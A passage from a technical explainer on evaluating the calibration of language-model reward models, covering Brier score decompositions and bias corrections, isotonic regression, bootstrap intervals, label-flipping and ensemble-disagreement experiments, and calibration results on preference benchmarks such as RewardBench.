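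More bins make the problem worse. With 100 bins of 30 pairs, the calibrated model's ECE averages 0.064. With the same number of bins, a test set four times as large halves the ECE due to chance and cuts the reliability term due to chance to a quarter.

Symmetrising the test set by entering each pair in both orders does not help. It turns 3,000 pairs into 6,000 entries, but the second entry for each pair repeats the first with the sign of the error reversed. Software that treats the entries as independent will report standard errors about 30% too small. Using one confidence per pair is safer.

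Chance inflates resolution too. If a model with 70% accuracy has confidences unrelated to its errors, its true confidence resolution is zero, but the estimate from ten bins averages 0.0006 on 3,000 pairs and 0.006 on 300. The second figure is over a quarter of model B's 0.0225, so uninformative confidences can look informative on a small test set.

### Subtracting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, estimate the noise in each bin and subtract it. If bin k has nₖ pairs, average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, and the whole test set has n pairs and accuracy a, the corrected terms are

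reliability = Σ (nₖ/n) [(cₖ − aₖ)² − aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

confidence resolution = Σ (nₖ/n) [(aₖ − a)² − aₖ(1 − aₖ)/(nₖ − 1)] + a(1 − a)/(n − 1).

For example, a bin of 300 pairs with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a squared gap of 0.0009. Subtracting the estimated noise of 0.1875/299, or 0.0006, leaves 0.0003. Noise in the overall accuracy lowers the estimated resolution, and the last term in the second formula corrects for this. Outcome uncertainty is slightly too low when estimated from a sample, so it is raised by the same a(1 − a)/(n − 1). Neither adjustment applies to preferences on a symmetrised set, because the overall frequency is fixed.

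Ferro and Fricker show that no decomposition can be entirely unbiased, but theirs has smaller biases than Murphy's. In *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* (2011), Bröcker argues that the uncorrected terms overstate the gain from recalibration, because the new probabilities are fitted to the same outcomes used to score them.

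The correction can change a conclusion. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) applied it to ten years of daily forecasts of unusual warmth in Dresden, using ten bins. Reliability fell from 0.0009 to 0.0004, with a standard error of about 0.0005, so the forecasts were indistinguishable from calibrated ones. Resolution changed little, from 0.0542 to 0.0537.

Corrected terms are sometimes negative. This is expected for a calibrated model, because an estimate that averages zero must sometimes fall below zero.

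### Isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues let the data choose the bins. Their method, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as confidence rises. An algorithm called "pool adjacent violators" computes it:

1. Sort the pairs by confidence, and give each pair its own outcome (1 if the pick is right, 0 if wrong) as a first estimate of accuracy.
2. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, merge the two groups and replace both estimates with their joint average.
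3. Repeat until the estimates never fall.

Suppose five pairs have confidences 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the second and third outcomes are out of order, so the algorithm merges those pairs, and the fitted accuracies are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The decomposition compares three Brier scores, as in Siegert's reading of Murphy's terms. The Brier score is 0.2005 for the original confidences, 0.1 for the fitted accuracies, and 0.24 when every pair is given the overall accuracy of 0.6. Miscalibration is 0.2005 − 0.1 = 0.1005, and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.1 = 0.14.

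The terms are never negative, they add up exactly, and nobody has to choose the number of bins. The method also works for log loss and any other proper scoring rule. In the Niger example, two forecasting methods had almost the same miscalibration (0.018 and 0.017) but different discrimination (0.030 and 0.056).

In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than fixed or equal-count bins at every sample size, except when the curve was nearly flat. In that case, a very small number of bins did slightly better. This matters for reward models, because a model whose confidence is about the same whether it is right or wrong has a nearly flat curve.

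CORP assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues defend this assumption for models trained on log loss, arguing that with unlimited data such training produces a rising curve. But they also assume that test cases resemble the training data, and developers often test reward models on prompts that differ from that data.

If the assumption fails, CORP can hide a serious fault. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, with these results on 1,000 pairs:

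| Confidence | Pairs | Actual accuracy | Accuracy fitted by CORP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model does no better than a coin toss on its most confident picks, but CORP merges them with the good picks at 0.75. As a result, CORP measures miscalibration as 0.030, compared with 0.041 under Murphy's formula, and discrimination as 0.002, compared with 0.012. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, the fitted curve has a flat stretch. A flat stretch can also mean that accuracy is constant there. Plotting equal-count bins on the same chart distinguishes the two cases.

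CORP does not remove the upward bias either, because it fits the curve to the same labels it then uses for scoring. In the five-pair example, it estimates accuracies of 0 and 1 from only one or two pairs. For the same reason, a recalibrated model must be tested on pairs that were not used to recalibrate it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it.

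Cross-validation, by contrast, tends to underestimate miscalibration. A developer splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration curve on four and measures how much it improves the score on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. An imperfect curve improves the score by less than the ideal one would, so the result is, on average, a lower bound on the miscalibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to ECE and tested it on data with known calibration errors, built from 176 real two-class classifiers. Most estimators fitted to the test labels overestimated ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, while the cross-validated ones did so in 13% to 34%. The paper's default version typically recovered 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the squared calibration error, so a low cross-validated reliability term is weak evidence of good calibration. Ordinary ECE with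 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default version.

### Intervals and comparisons

Log loss and the Brier score are averages over pairs, so their uncertainty is easy to estimate. For the calibrated model tested on 3,000 pairs, the Brier scores of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.187, so the standard error of the average is 0.187/√3,000 ≈ 0.0034.

This assumes independent pairs, as do CORP's uncertainty bands. Preference test sets often contain several pairs for each prompt, and a misinterpreted prompt may lead to errors on all of its pairs. If 1,000 prompts supply three pairs each and scores within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score doubles, and the 3,000 pairs give only as much precision as 1,500 independent ones. Bootstrapping by prompt accounts for this correlation. Each round draws 1,000 prompts at random with replacement,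 keeps all the pairs for each, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval.

The bootstrap is much less reliable for ECE. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari et al., 2024) found that bootstrap intervals miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data. For the calibrated model, resampled ECEs would average about 0.029, further from the true value of zero than the original 0.020. The paper gives a formula for intervals around a bias-corrected squared error, and these intervals can include zero.

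A simpler check is to simulate a calibrated model. For each pair, randomly mark the prediction correct with probability equal to its stated confidence, then recompute the ECE, and repeat the whole process many times. If the real ECE lies within the simulated range, the test set gives no evidence of miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same method to draw consistency bands around the diagonal of their plots.

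Two reward models tested on the same pairs call for a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on every pair, averages the differences, and bootstraps them by prompt. Suppose each model's Brier score has a standard error of 0.0034. If the two models' scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 0.0048. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs, because both models score badly on the same pairs, the standard error of the difference is 0.0015. An improvement of 0.005 is then clear, although the models' separate confidence intervals would overlap.

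### From raw scores to a reported table

For one reward model, the steps are:

1. Score both responses in each pair. Compute the confidence from the absolute score difference and record whether the pick matches the rater label, counting ties as half right. If the model needs recalibration, fit the temperature on prompts outside the test set.
2. Average the log loss and Brier score, and bootstrap both by prompt.
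3. Sort the pairs into ten equal-count bins. Compute ECE, corrected reliability and corrected confidence resolution.
4. Simulate outcomes from the stated confidences to find the ECE expected by chance.
5. Plot the CORP curve with the ten bins on top, and look for stretches where accuracy falls as confidence rises.
6. Compute AUROC for error detection and accuracy on the more confident half, again with bootstrap intervals.

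For the calibrated model, with 3,000 pairs from 3,000 different prompts, the average results would be as follows.

| Measure | Average result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 0.8 points |
| Log loss | 0.578 | 0.008 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.003 |
| ECE (0.020 expected by chance) | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Reliability, corrected | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Confidence resolution, corrected | 0.013 | 0.002 |
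| Outcome uncertainty for "the pick is right" | 0.210 | 0.003 |
| AUROC for error detection | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on the more confident half | 80% | 1 point |

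## Controlled experiments with altered or known labels

A test set with one label per pair can't show how far a forecast is from the true label probability on any particular pair. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the labels. Shen and colleagues (2024) corrupted a known share of the training labels and measured the effect on calibration. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, replaced the human raters with a model whose label probabilities they knew exactly. Both experiments used models that are small and old by today's standards, but later work has repeated parts of these experiments.

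### Flipping labels at random

Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training pairs but left the test labels unchanged. They then trained reward models on the altered data, using four public datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

Accuracy held up fairly well when labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI systems wrote and ranked the responses, models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on its evaluation set. Some combinations of model and dataset did worse, such as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that kept only 79% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between an assistant's replies.

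Shen and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs for testing reward models. The ECE was 0.183 after training on the original UltraFeedback labels and 0.086 after training with 30% of the labels flipped, so worse training data cut the measured calibration error by more than half.

Keeping 94% of the accuracy means losing more than 6% of the improvement over guessing, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the best accuracy was 75%, then 94% of it is 70.5%, and the margin over guessing falls from 25 percentage points to 20.5. The accuracy part of resolution is the square of that margin, so it falls by about a third, from 0.0625 to 0.042.

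### Why the calibration error fell

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the preference probabilities gathered around 0.5. Training on log loss should have exactly this effect. If p is the probability that raters prefer the first response, the earlier formula for labels that flip with probability ε can be rewritten as

0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5).

With ε = 0.3, every forecast moves to 40% of its former distance from 0.5, so a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and none can exceed 0.7. This crudely recalibrates a model that was overconfident on RewardBench.

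As with softened labels, this shrinkage preserves the order of the forecasts, so it does harm only when data are limited. Undoing it requires multiplying each forecast's distance from 0.5 by 2.5, which also multiplies the sampling error. Matching the precision of the original labels would therefore take at least 2.5² (about six) times as many flipped labels.

The next table shows why we can't use ECE to distinguish harmless shrinkage from a real loss. The numbers are invented, but ECE falls by about as much as it did in the experiment. Each model assigns one confidence to half its pairs and a second confidence to the other half.

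| Training labels | Confidence | Share right | ECE | Brier score | Resolution on preferences | AUROC for error detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.212 | 0.0725 | 0.63 |
| 30% flipped, forecasts only shrink | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.190 | 0.0725 | 0.63 |
| 30% flipped, model also learns less | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.212 | 0.0442 | 0.51 |

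The two models trained on flipped labels have the same ECE, though one of them has almost no ability left to flag its errors. That model also has about the same Brier score as the model trained on the original labels, because its lower reliability term (0.006, down from 0.035) offsets its lost resolution. The loss appears only when the score is split into its components. After perfect recalibration, the model trained on the original labels would score 0.178 and the other 0.206.

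Shen and colleagues did not report a Brier score, a log loss or any term of the decomposition, so their results don't show which of the two flipped-label models their model resembled. They mention that a constant forecast can have a perfect ECE. A developer who wanted only a lower ECE could have used temperature scaling without changing the labels.

There is some reason to expect random flips to do real damage to the ranking, since on average they act like label smoothing. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with several strengths of smoothing. Stronger smoothing consistently made it harder to filter out errors by confidence, even where it improved accuracy.

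Their explanation concerns the slope of the loss, and it carries over to pairs. If the model currently forecasts q for its pick, the expected slope with respect to the score difference is

(q − p) + 2ε(p − 0.5).

The second term, which comes from the label flips, lowers confidence most on the picks most likely to be right. This does no harm to a network that reaches its target on every pair, but it can shrink the difference in confidence between right and wrong picks in a network that fits some pairs better than others.

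### Newer label-flipping tests

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models from two pre-2025 models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, and DeBERTa stayed above 61% with up to 30% flipped. The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

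At a flip rate of 50%, the share of test pairs on which a model was confident and right fell from 39% to almost zero, while the share on which it was confident and wrong did not rise. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' view that random flips make a model uncertain rather than reverse its preferences.

With 30% of labels flipped, the model picked a different response from its clean-trained counterpart on 20% of test pairs. Shrinkage alone can't explain this because it never changes a pick, though retraining on clean labels might also have changed some picks. The correlation between a response's score and its length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so the models seem to have relied more on length, a superficial cue, as the labels got worse.

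Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt and used a reward model trained on clean labels to judge the choices. The model trained with half its labels flipped chose no better than chance. Its own scores for the chosen responses still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar test on RewardBench. Average accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% with half the labels replaced at random, and 53.2% with all of them replaced. A random replacement is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels flips roughly a quarter of all labels. These newer results cover accuracy and scores, so the evidence for the fall in ECE still comes from the 2024 experiment.

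Real labelling errors are probably spread unevenly, although these experiments assume an even spread. *When Human Preferences Flip* argues that the chance of a flip depends on the content of the pair and on how the two responses compare. Wu's experiment with people also suggests that errors are uneven. Fifty participants chose between pairs of HH-RLHF responses and then explained some of their choices. For 4 of each person's 20 pairs, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen, and participants did not object to 91% of these swaps. They also agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56% of pairs. Many of the recorded preferences must therefore be weak, and weak preferences are the easiest to record wrongly.

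To imitate such errors, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest score differences. This nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned and changed 40% of DeBERTa's picks. Flipping the 30% with the largest differences changed 23% of its picks. Uniform flipping may therefore do less harm than the same number of real mistakes.

### Ensemble disagreement as a signal of doubt

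Flipping labels shows how a single model's confidence responds to bad data. Gleave and Irving instead studied disagreement within an ensemble. If several reward models fit the training data about equally well but give a new pair very different probabilities, the data presumably didn't settle that kind of comparison, and labeling more pairs like it should help.

They built their ensembles from small language models in DeepMind's Gopher family. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised final layer. They then trained the whole network, using a different random half of the data for each member. The training data consisted of about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts.

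The ensemble's average preference probabilities were well calibrated, more so for larger models and larger training sets. Gleave and Irving then tried the ensemble for active learning, in which the model chooses the pairs that people label next. They allowed a 417-million-parameter model 4,096 labels. For each label, the method drew 16 pairs at random and selected the one that looked most informative.

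Picking the pair with the most variance between members' probabilities did not significantly beat choosing at random over five training runs. Neither did picking the pair with the lowest confidence or the pair that a randomly chosen member scored highest.

Selecting pairs by low confidence probably fails because raters often split over those pairs, so one more label is close to random. Selecting by ensemble disagreement should avoid this problem, because the ensemble's members can all give such a pair a probability near one half. Its failure is therefore harder to explain. Disagreement might not track the model's errors, the selection rule might make poor use of a good signal, or all the pairs might have been about equally informative.

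### A labeller with known probabilities

Gleave and Irving trained a reward model, which they called the oracle, on all the human choices and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels at random from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. For each test pair, they could then measure the ensemble's error directly, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probability and the oracle's, and compare that error with the variance between ensemble members.

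The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Even the largest ensemble's disagreement therefore accounted for only about 13% of the variance in ranks (0.36² ≈ 0.13). Giving each member a different sample of the data made no significant difference.

An ensemble's average probability can be well calibrated with any relationship between its members' disagreement and its errors. Suppose the average probability for the ensemble's pick is 0.70 on every pair. On half the pairs every member gives 0.70, and on the other half the members range from 0.50 to 0.90. The table gives three possible sets of true probabilities. Where a cell lists two probabilities, each applies to half of the pairs in that cell.

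| Where the average is wrong | True probability, members agree | True probability, members disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Where members disagree | 0.70 | 0.50 or 0.90 |
| Where members agree | 0.50 or 0.90 | 0.70 |

Raters choose the ensemble's pick on 70% of pairs in every cell, so the ensemble average is calibrated in all three cases and has the same log loss, Brier score and AUROC. Yet disagreement is a good guide to error in one case and misleading in another. Comparing accuracy on high- and low-disagreement pairs wouldn't distinguish the cases either, since it is 70% for both. The cases differ only in grouping loss, which can be measured because the oracle's probabilities are known.

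Despite the weak correlation, the ensemble's confidence helped to separate right picks from wrong ones, since accuracy rose with confidence in the calibration plots. However, the extra signal that developers build ensembles to get was poor.

### Why members share their mistakes

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model reduces the number of labels needed, but leaves little room for members to differ. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports this explanation with the finding that reward models built on separately pretrained language models agreed much less with each other than models that differed only in fine-tuning.

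Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what follows when members share errors. Suppose each member's score for a response has an error c that all members share, plus an independent error u of its own. For J members,

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) Var(u).

The shared error doesn't affect the disagreement between members. If Var(c) is 0.9 and Var(u) is 0.3, the average of three members' scores has an error variance of 1.0, and their expected disagreement is 0.2. Going to 42 members raises the disagreement to 0.29 but lowers the error variance only to 0.91. No other analysis of the scores can recover the shared error either, because a response that every member underrates by the same amount gets the same scores as a slightly worse response that every member rates correctly. Detecting a shared error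 requires an outside standard, such as Gleave and Irving's oracle.

This bears on their suggestion that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough, which they extrapolate from the rise between 3 members and 42. Part of that rise must occur because larger ensembles measure disagreement more precisely. If members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is as large as the variance itself with 3 members, and about a fifth as large with 42. Most of the measurement noise is gone by 42 members, so thousands of members of the same kind would probably add little.

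Disagreement between reward models may still be useful in extreme cases. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a test with two reward models that differed only in their random seeds, where a third model supplied the true scores. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses the researchers had searched out for high disagreement. These correlations concern the quality of the responses rather than the size of the reward models' errors, but they suggest that very high disagreement is a warning even where moderate disagreement means little.

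### Later attempts to choose better data

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) revisited the Reddit comparisons that had given a null result for active learning. They attribute that result to poor uncertainty estimates and to redundancy, since a method that requests labels in batches may pick many near-copies of one uncertain pair. Their method also favours prompts unlike those already labelled. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on the Reddit data and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles.

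*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports another null result, on newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. The researchers trained the language model directly on preferences and chose pairs by the model's own uncertainty and by the implied score difference, so they did not test ensembles. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per update, but it did prevent some Gemma 2B training runs from collapsing.

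In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) attached 100 small networks to one 9-billion-parameter reward model. Each network had a fixed random component to keep it different from the rest. For every prompt, the system generated 16 responses and requested a label for the pair on which the networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method trained on 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the models continuously as labels arrived, but selecting pairs by disagreement improved the results further.

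*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses disagreement among the members of an ensemble to decide which prompts need an outside label. When the members mostly agree on the best response, the ensemble supplies the label. On language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this gave higher win rates than three competing methods for the same number of outside labels. A test at 8 billion parameters used only one training run.

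These successes complicate the explanation from shared pretraining, because the ensemble members share even more than Gleave and Irving's did. The 100 networks of Asghari and colleagues all sit on a single underlying model, as do the ensemble members in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). The supply of pairs is a likelier explanation. Gleave and Irving had to choose from a fixed stock of comparisons, and warned that this might understate the benefit of active learning. Sixteen fresh responses make 120 possible pairs for each prompt, many of them nearly identical. Disagreement may be useful simply for avoiding those pairs, even if it is a poor guide to error on ordinary ones.

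### What a simulated labeller leaves out

An oracle lets researchers separate a model's error from rater disagreement on every pair, but they have to treat the oracle's output as the truth. Gleave and Irving's reward models matched human labels on 61% to 65% of Reddit test pairs, even when trained on all the data. If their oracle overrated long summaries, an ensemble that overrated them equally would have counted as free of error.

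The oracle is also unusually easy to imitate. It gives every summary a single score, so a Bradley–Terry ensemble can in principle reproduce its preferences exactly, whereas people's choices may not fit on one scale. The only noise in its labels is random and independent. Human raters get tired, interpret instructions differently and are swayed by the same features of style, and such errors would affect every member of an ensemble at once. The correlation of 0.36 may therefore overstate how well disagreement within an ensemble predicts error about human preferences. Gleave and Irving add that they studied only summarisation, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat, and only one way of estimating uncertainty.

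Simulated labels matter even more for the recent positive results. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both to label the data and to evaluate the outcome. Singhal and colleagues also measured win rates with the reward model that supplied their labels, though they ran another test with an outside judge. A method that learns the simulator's quirks faster would score well when evaluated by that simulator, whether or not people liked the results. Melo and colleagues used recorded human choices, so their smaller savings are better evidence about human preferences than the tenfold gain.

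## Measurements on preference benchmarks

Researchers have tested many reward models for calibration on public benchmarks, but no published study appears to split a reward model's score into Murphy's three terms. Most studies report accuracy and ECE, and a few add a Brier score. *RewardUQ* introduces a ranking score that depends on which choices the model is confident about. These measures give some information about resolution, but less than a full decomposition would.

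### Confident and unconfident picks

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of making a reward model estimate its own uncertainty. Each gives every response a score r and an uncertainty u.

| Method | What the developer trains | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model | Spread of the 20 scores |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of small add-on weights throughout the language model | Spread of the 8 scores |
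| Dropout | A language model trained directly on preferences, whose response probabilities imply a score | Spread of the scores when random parts of the network are switched off, 20 times over |
| Bayesian linear layer | One linear layer on top of a fixed language model | How loosely the training data determine the layer's weights |

The true score supposedly lies between r − βu and r + βu, where β is a number the developer chooses. A pick counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap, that is, if the score difference exceeds β(u₁ + u₂). So a pick can count as unconfident despite a large score difference if both scores are very uncertain.

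Crossing this with whether the pick matches the rater label gives four groups. Model B from the earlier comparison is right on 85% of the half of the pairs where it is more confident and on 55% of the rest. If that first half counts as confident, its table is:

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Pick right | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Pick wrong | 7.5% | 22.5% |

Let CT be the share of all pairs with a confident right pick and CF the share with a confident wrong one. T and F are the total shares of right and wrong picks. The ranking score is

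RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where α lies between 0 and 1. *RewardUQ* uses 0.2.

With α = 0, the score is the fraction of right picks that are confident minus the fraction of wrong picks that are confident. Call these fractions h and f. A random right pick beats a random wrong one if the first is confident and the second is not, and they tie if both are confident or neither is. Counting ties as half,

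AUROC = h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½(1 + h − f).

The ranking score h − f therefore equals 2 × AUROC − 1 for a signal with two levels. For model B it is 0.607 − 0.25 = 0.357, which matches the AUROC of 0.68 calculated earlier. With α = 1, the score is CT − CF, which depends much more on accuracy.

### Ways to raise the ranking score

The next table tests the score on model B and three alternatives whose uncertainty estimates or picks are plainly worse.

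| Model | Accuracy | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 70% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Every pick marked confident | 70% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Every pick marked confident | 80% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model B with its unconfident picks reversed | 65% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

A model that marks every pick as confident gives no sign of which picks are wrong, yet it scores 0.24 with α = 0.2. At 80% accuracy, it narrowly beats model B. *RewardUQ* chose α to balance accuracy against confidence, so a model can get a high ranking score without good uncertainty estimates.

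The last row shows a more troubling result. Reversing model B's unconfident picks lowers its accuracy by five percentage points but raises its ranking score. This happens for any α below 1, because changing an unconfident pick from right to wrong shrinks the first denominator and enlarges the second. Nobody would reverse picks on purpose, but if two models make the same confident picks, the one that does worse on the remaining pairs will rank higher.

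The score also depends on β, which sets the cut-off for counting a pick as confident. For the calibrated model from the section on finite test sets, whose confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9, the score with α = 0.2 is 0.19 if the cut-off is 0.8. It rises to 0.32 if the cut-off is 0.63, the best possible for this model. *RewardUQ* set β to 2 for the head ensemble and dropout but to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear layer, so some of the differences between methods may come from the choice of cut-off. The AUROC of the score difference divided by u₁ + u₂ would avoid this problem, because it needs no cut-off.

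The ranking score does not take the stated probabilities into account, so *RewardUQ* applies two calibration limits before ranking training settings such as the learning rate. It discards settings with an ECE above 0.05 on about 1,000 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, and those with a "bound" error above 0.01. The score intervals imply an upper limit on each preference probability, and the bound error is the average amount by which the observed frequency exceeds that limit.

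These limits would usually stop a developer from setting every u to zero to make all picks count as confident. With every u at zero, the upper limit on each preference probability would be the probability itself, and the bound error on a symmetrised test set would be half the ECE. Passing would require an ECE of at most 0.02, but sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.03 on 1,000 pairs. The limits would be less effective against the reversed picks. Model B's unconfident picks have a confidence of 0.55 and would now be right 45% of the time, which gives an ECE of exactly 0.05.

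### Low calibration error, different rankings

*RewardUQ* trained each method on UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, the largest with about 273,000 pairs, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. Some models started from Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork-Reward-V2, versions of Qwen 3 that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

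The study examined calibration most closely for Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 with these models, as did most of the other combinations. The study computed ECE within each of RewardBench's four categories and then averaged the results. This is a somewhat stricter test than usual, because overconfidence about safety can't cancel underconfidence about reasoning.

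The ranking scores varied much more. The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings but below the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the language model fixed, and both improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from plain Qwen 3, they scored below the adapter ensemble and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. The comparison covers only models of up to 4 billion parameters, because the adapter ensemble and dropout need more compute. For a developer using a fixed language model, the choice of starting model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of uncertainty method.

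Ranking score improved with model size, but with diminishing gains. As models grew, the share of confident right picks rose faster than the share of confident wrong picks fell, and *RewardUQ* attributes the smaller gains to overconfidence in the larger models. Bound error also jumped for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, possibly because of overfitting.

The small models had low ECE partly because their preference probabilities clustered around 0.5. They were slightly overconfident on the pairs where their probabilities were further from 0.5. A model's accuracy can't differ from its average confidence by more than its ECE, so a small model with an average confidence of 0.6 and an ECE below 0.1 must have an accuracy below 70%. A weak reward model can therefore have a low ECE if its confidence is suitably low.

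### Choosing among four responses

RewardBench 2 gives the reward model four responses to each prompt, one of which is correct. Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on its public leaderboard. They left out the Ties category, where several responses can be correct.

To get probabilities, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. The probability that a response is the best is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four responses. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. (The formula printed in their appendix uses the raw scores without exponentials. That would produce negative probabilities for some models, so it is presumably a slip in the notation.)

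They then pooled the four probabilities from every prompt and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins. This figure is not comparable with an ECE for pairs. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to its top response and 0.01 to each of the other three, and the top response is correct on 70% of prompts. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.27 for the top response. If the correct answers on the remaining prompts are spread evenly over the other three responses, each of those is correct 10% of the time and has a gap of 0.09. The average over all four is 0.135, half the ECE for the top responses alone.

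Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Thies and colleagues ranked the models by ECE and found that this ranking correlated most strongly, though not perfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among individual categories, the correlation was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a model detects off-topic answers, and weakest for Math and precise instruction following.

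Much of the link between accuracy and calibration error could arise because the benchmark's labels are nearly certain. Suppose two overconfident models both have an average confidence of 0.97 on pairs, but one identifies the better response 95% of the time and the other 75% of the time. If the labels are always right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.22, so each model's calibration error is its error rate minus 0.03.

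Now suppose that raters supply the labels and choose the worse response one time in four. The accuracies fall to 72.5% and 62.5%, and the gaps rise to 0.245 and 0.345. This halves the difference between the models, so differences in the scale of their scores matter more. If the weaker model's average confidence were 0.85, its gap would be 0.225 and it would appear better calibrated than the stronger one. With certain labels, the stronger model would still have the smaller gap after the same change, at 0.02 against 0.10.

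The link between accuracy and ECE also depends on the models being overconfident. If they were all underconfident, higher accuracy would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Temperature scaling, fitted separately for each model, would probably remove most of the correlation, since it would lower every ECE without changing which responses the models prefer. The part of ECE that accuracy doesn't explain could simply be the scale of the scores, though Thies and colleagues may be right in suggesting that calibration captures something meaningful that accuracy misses.

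To explain the weak correlations, they suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, so a model's confidence can follow the quality of the response, whereas a single mistake makes a mathematical answer wrong. Category size could also contribute. Each model's ECE pools predictions from all categories, so a category with few prompts has little influence on it and would tend to correlate less for that reason alone.

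Results for four responses may not hold for pairs, which developers use to train reward models. Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, a model can give calibrated probabilities for which of several items is best and still be miscalibrated on pairs of those items, and that the reverse can also happen.

### When ECE and the Brier score disagree

Zhou and Biyik are unusual in reporting both ECE and the Brier score. Their method, PreferenceEKF, trains a small reward model with an extended Kalman filter. The filter updates its estimates of the model's parameters and their uncertainty after each new label. To keep the calculation manageable, it tracks only 200 combinations of parameters.

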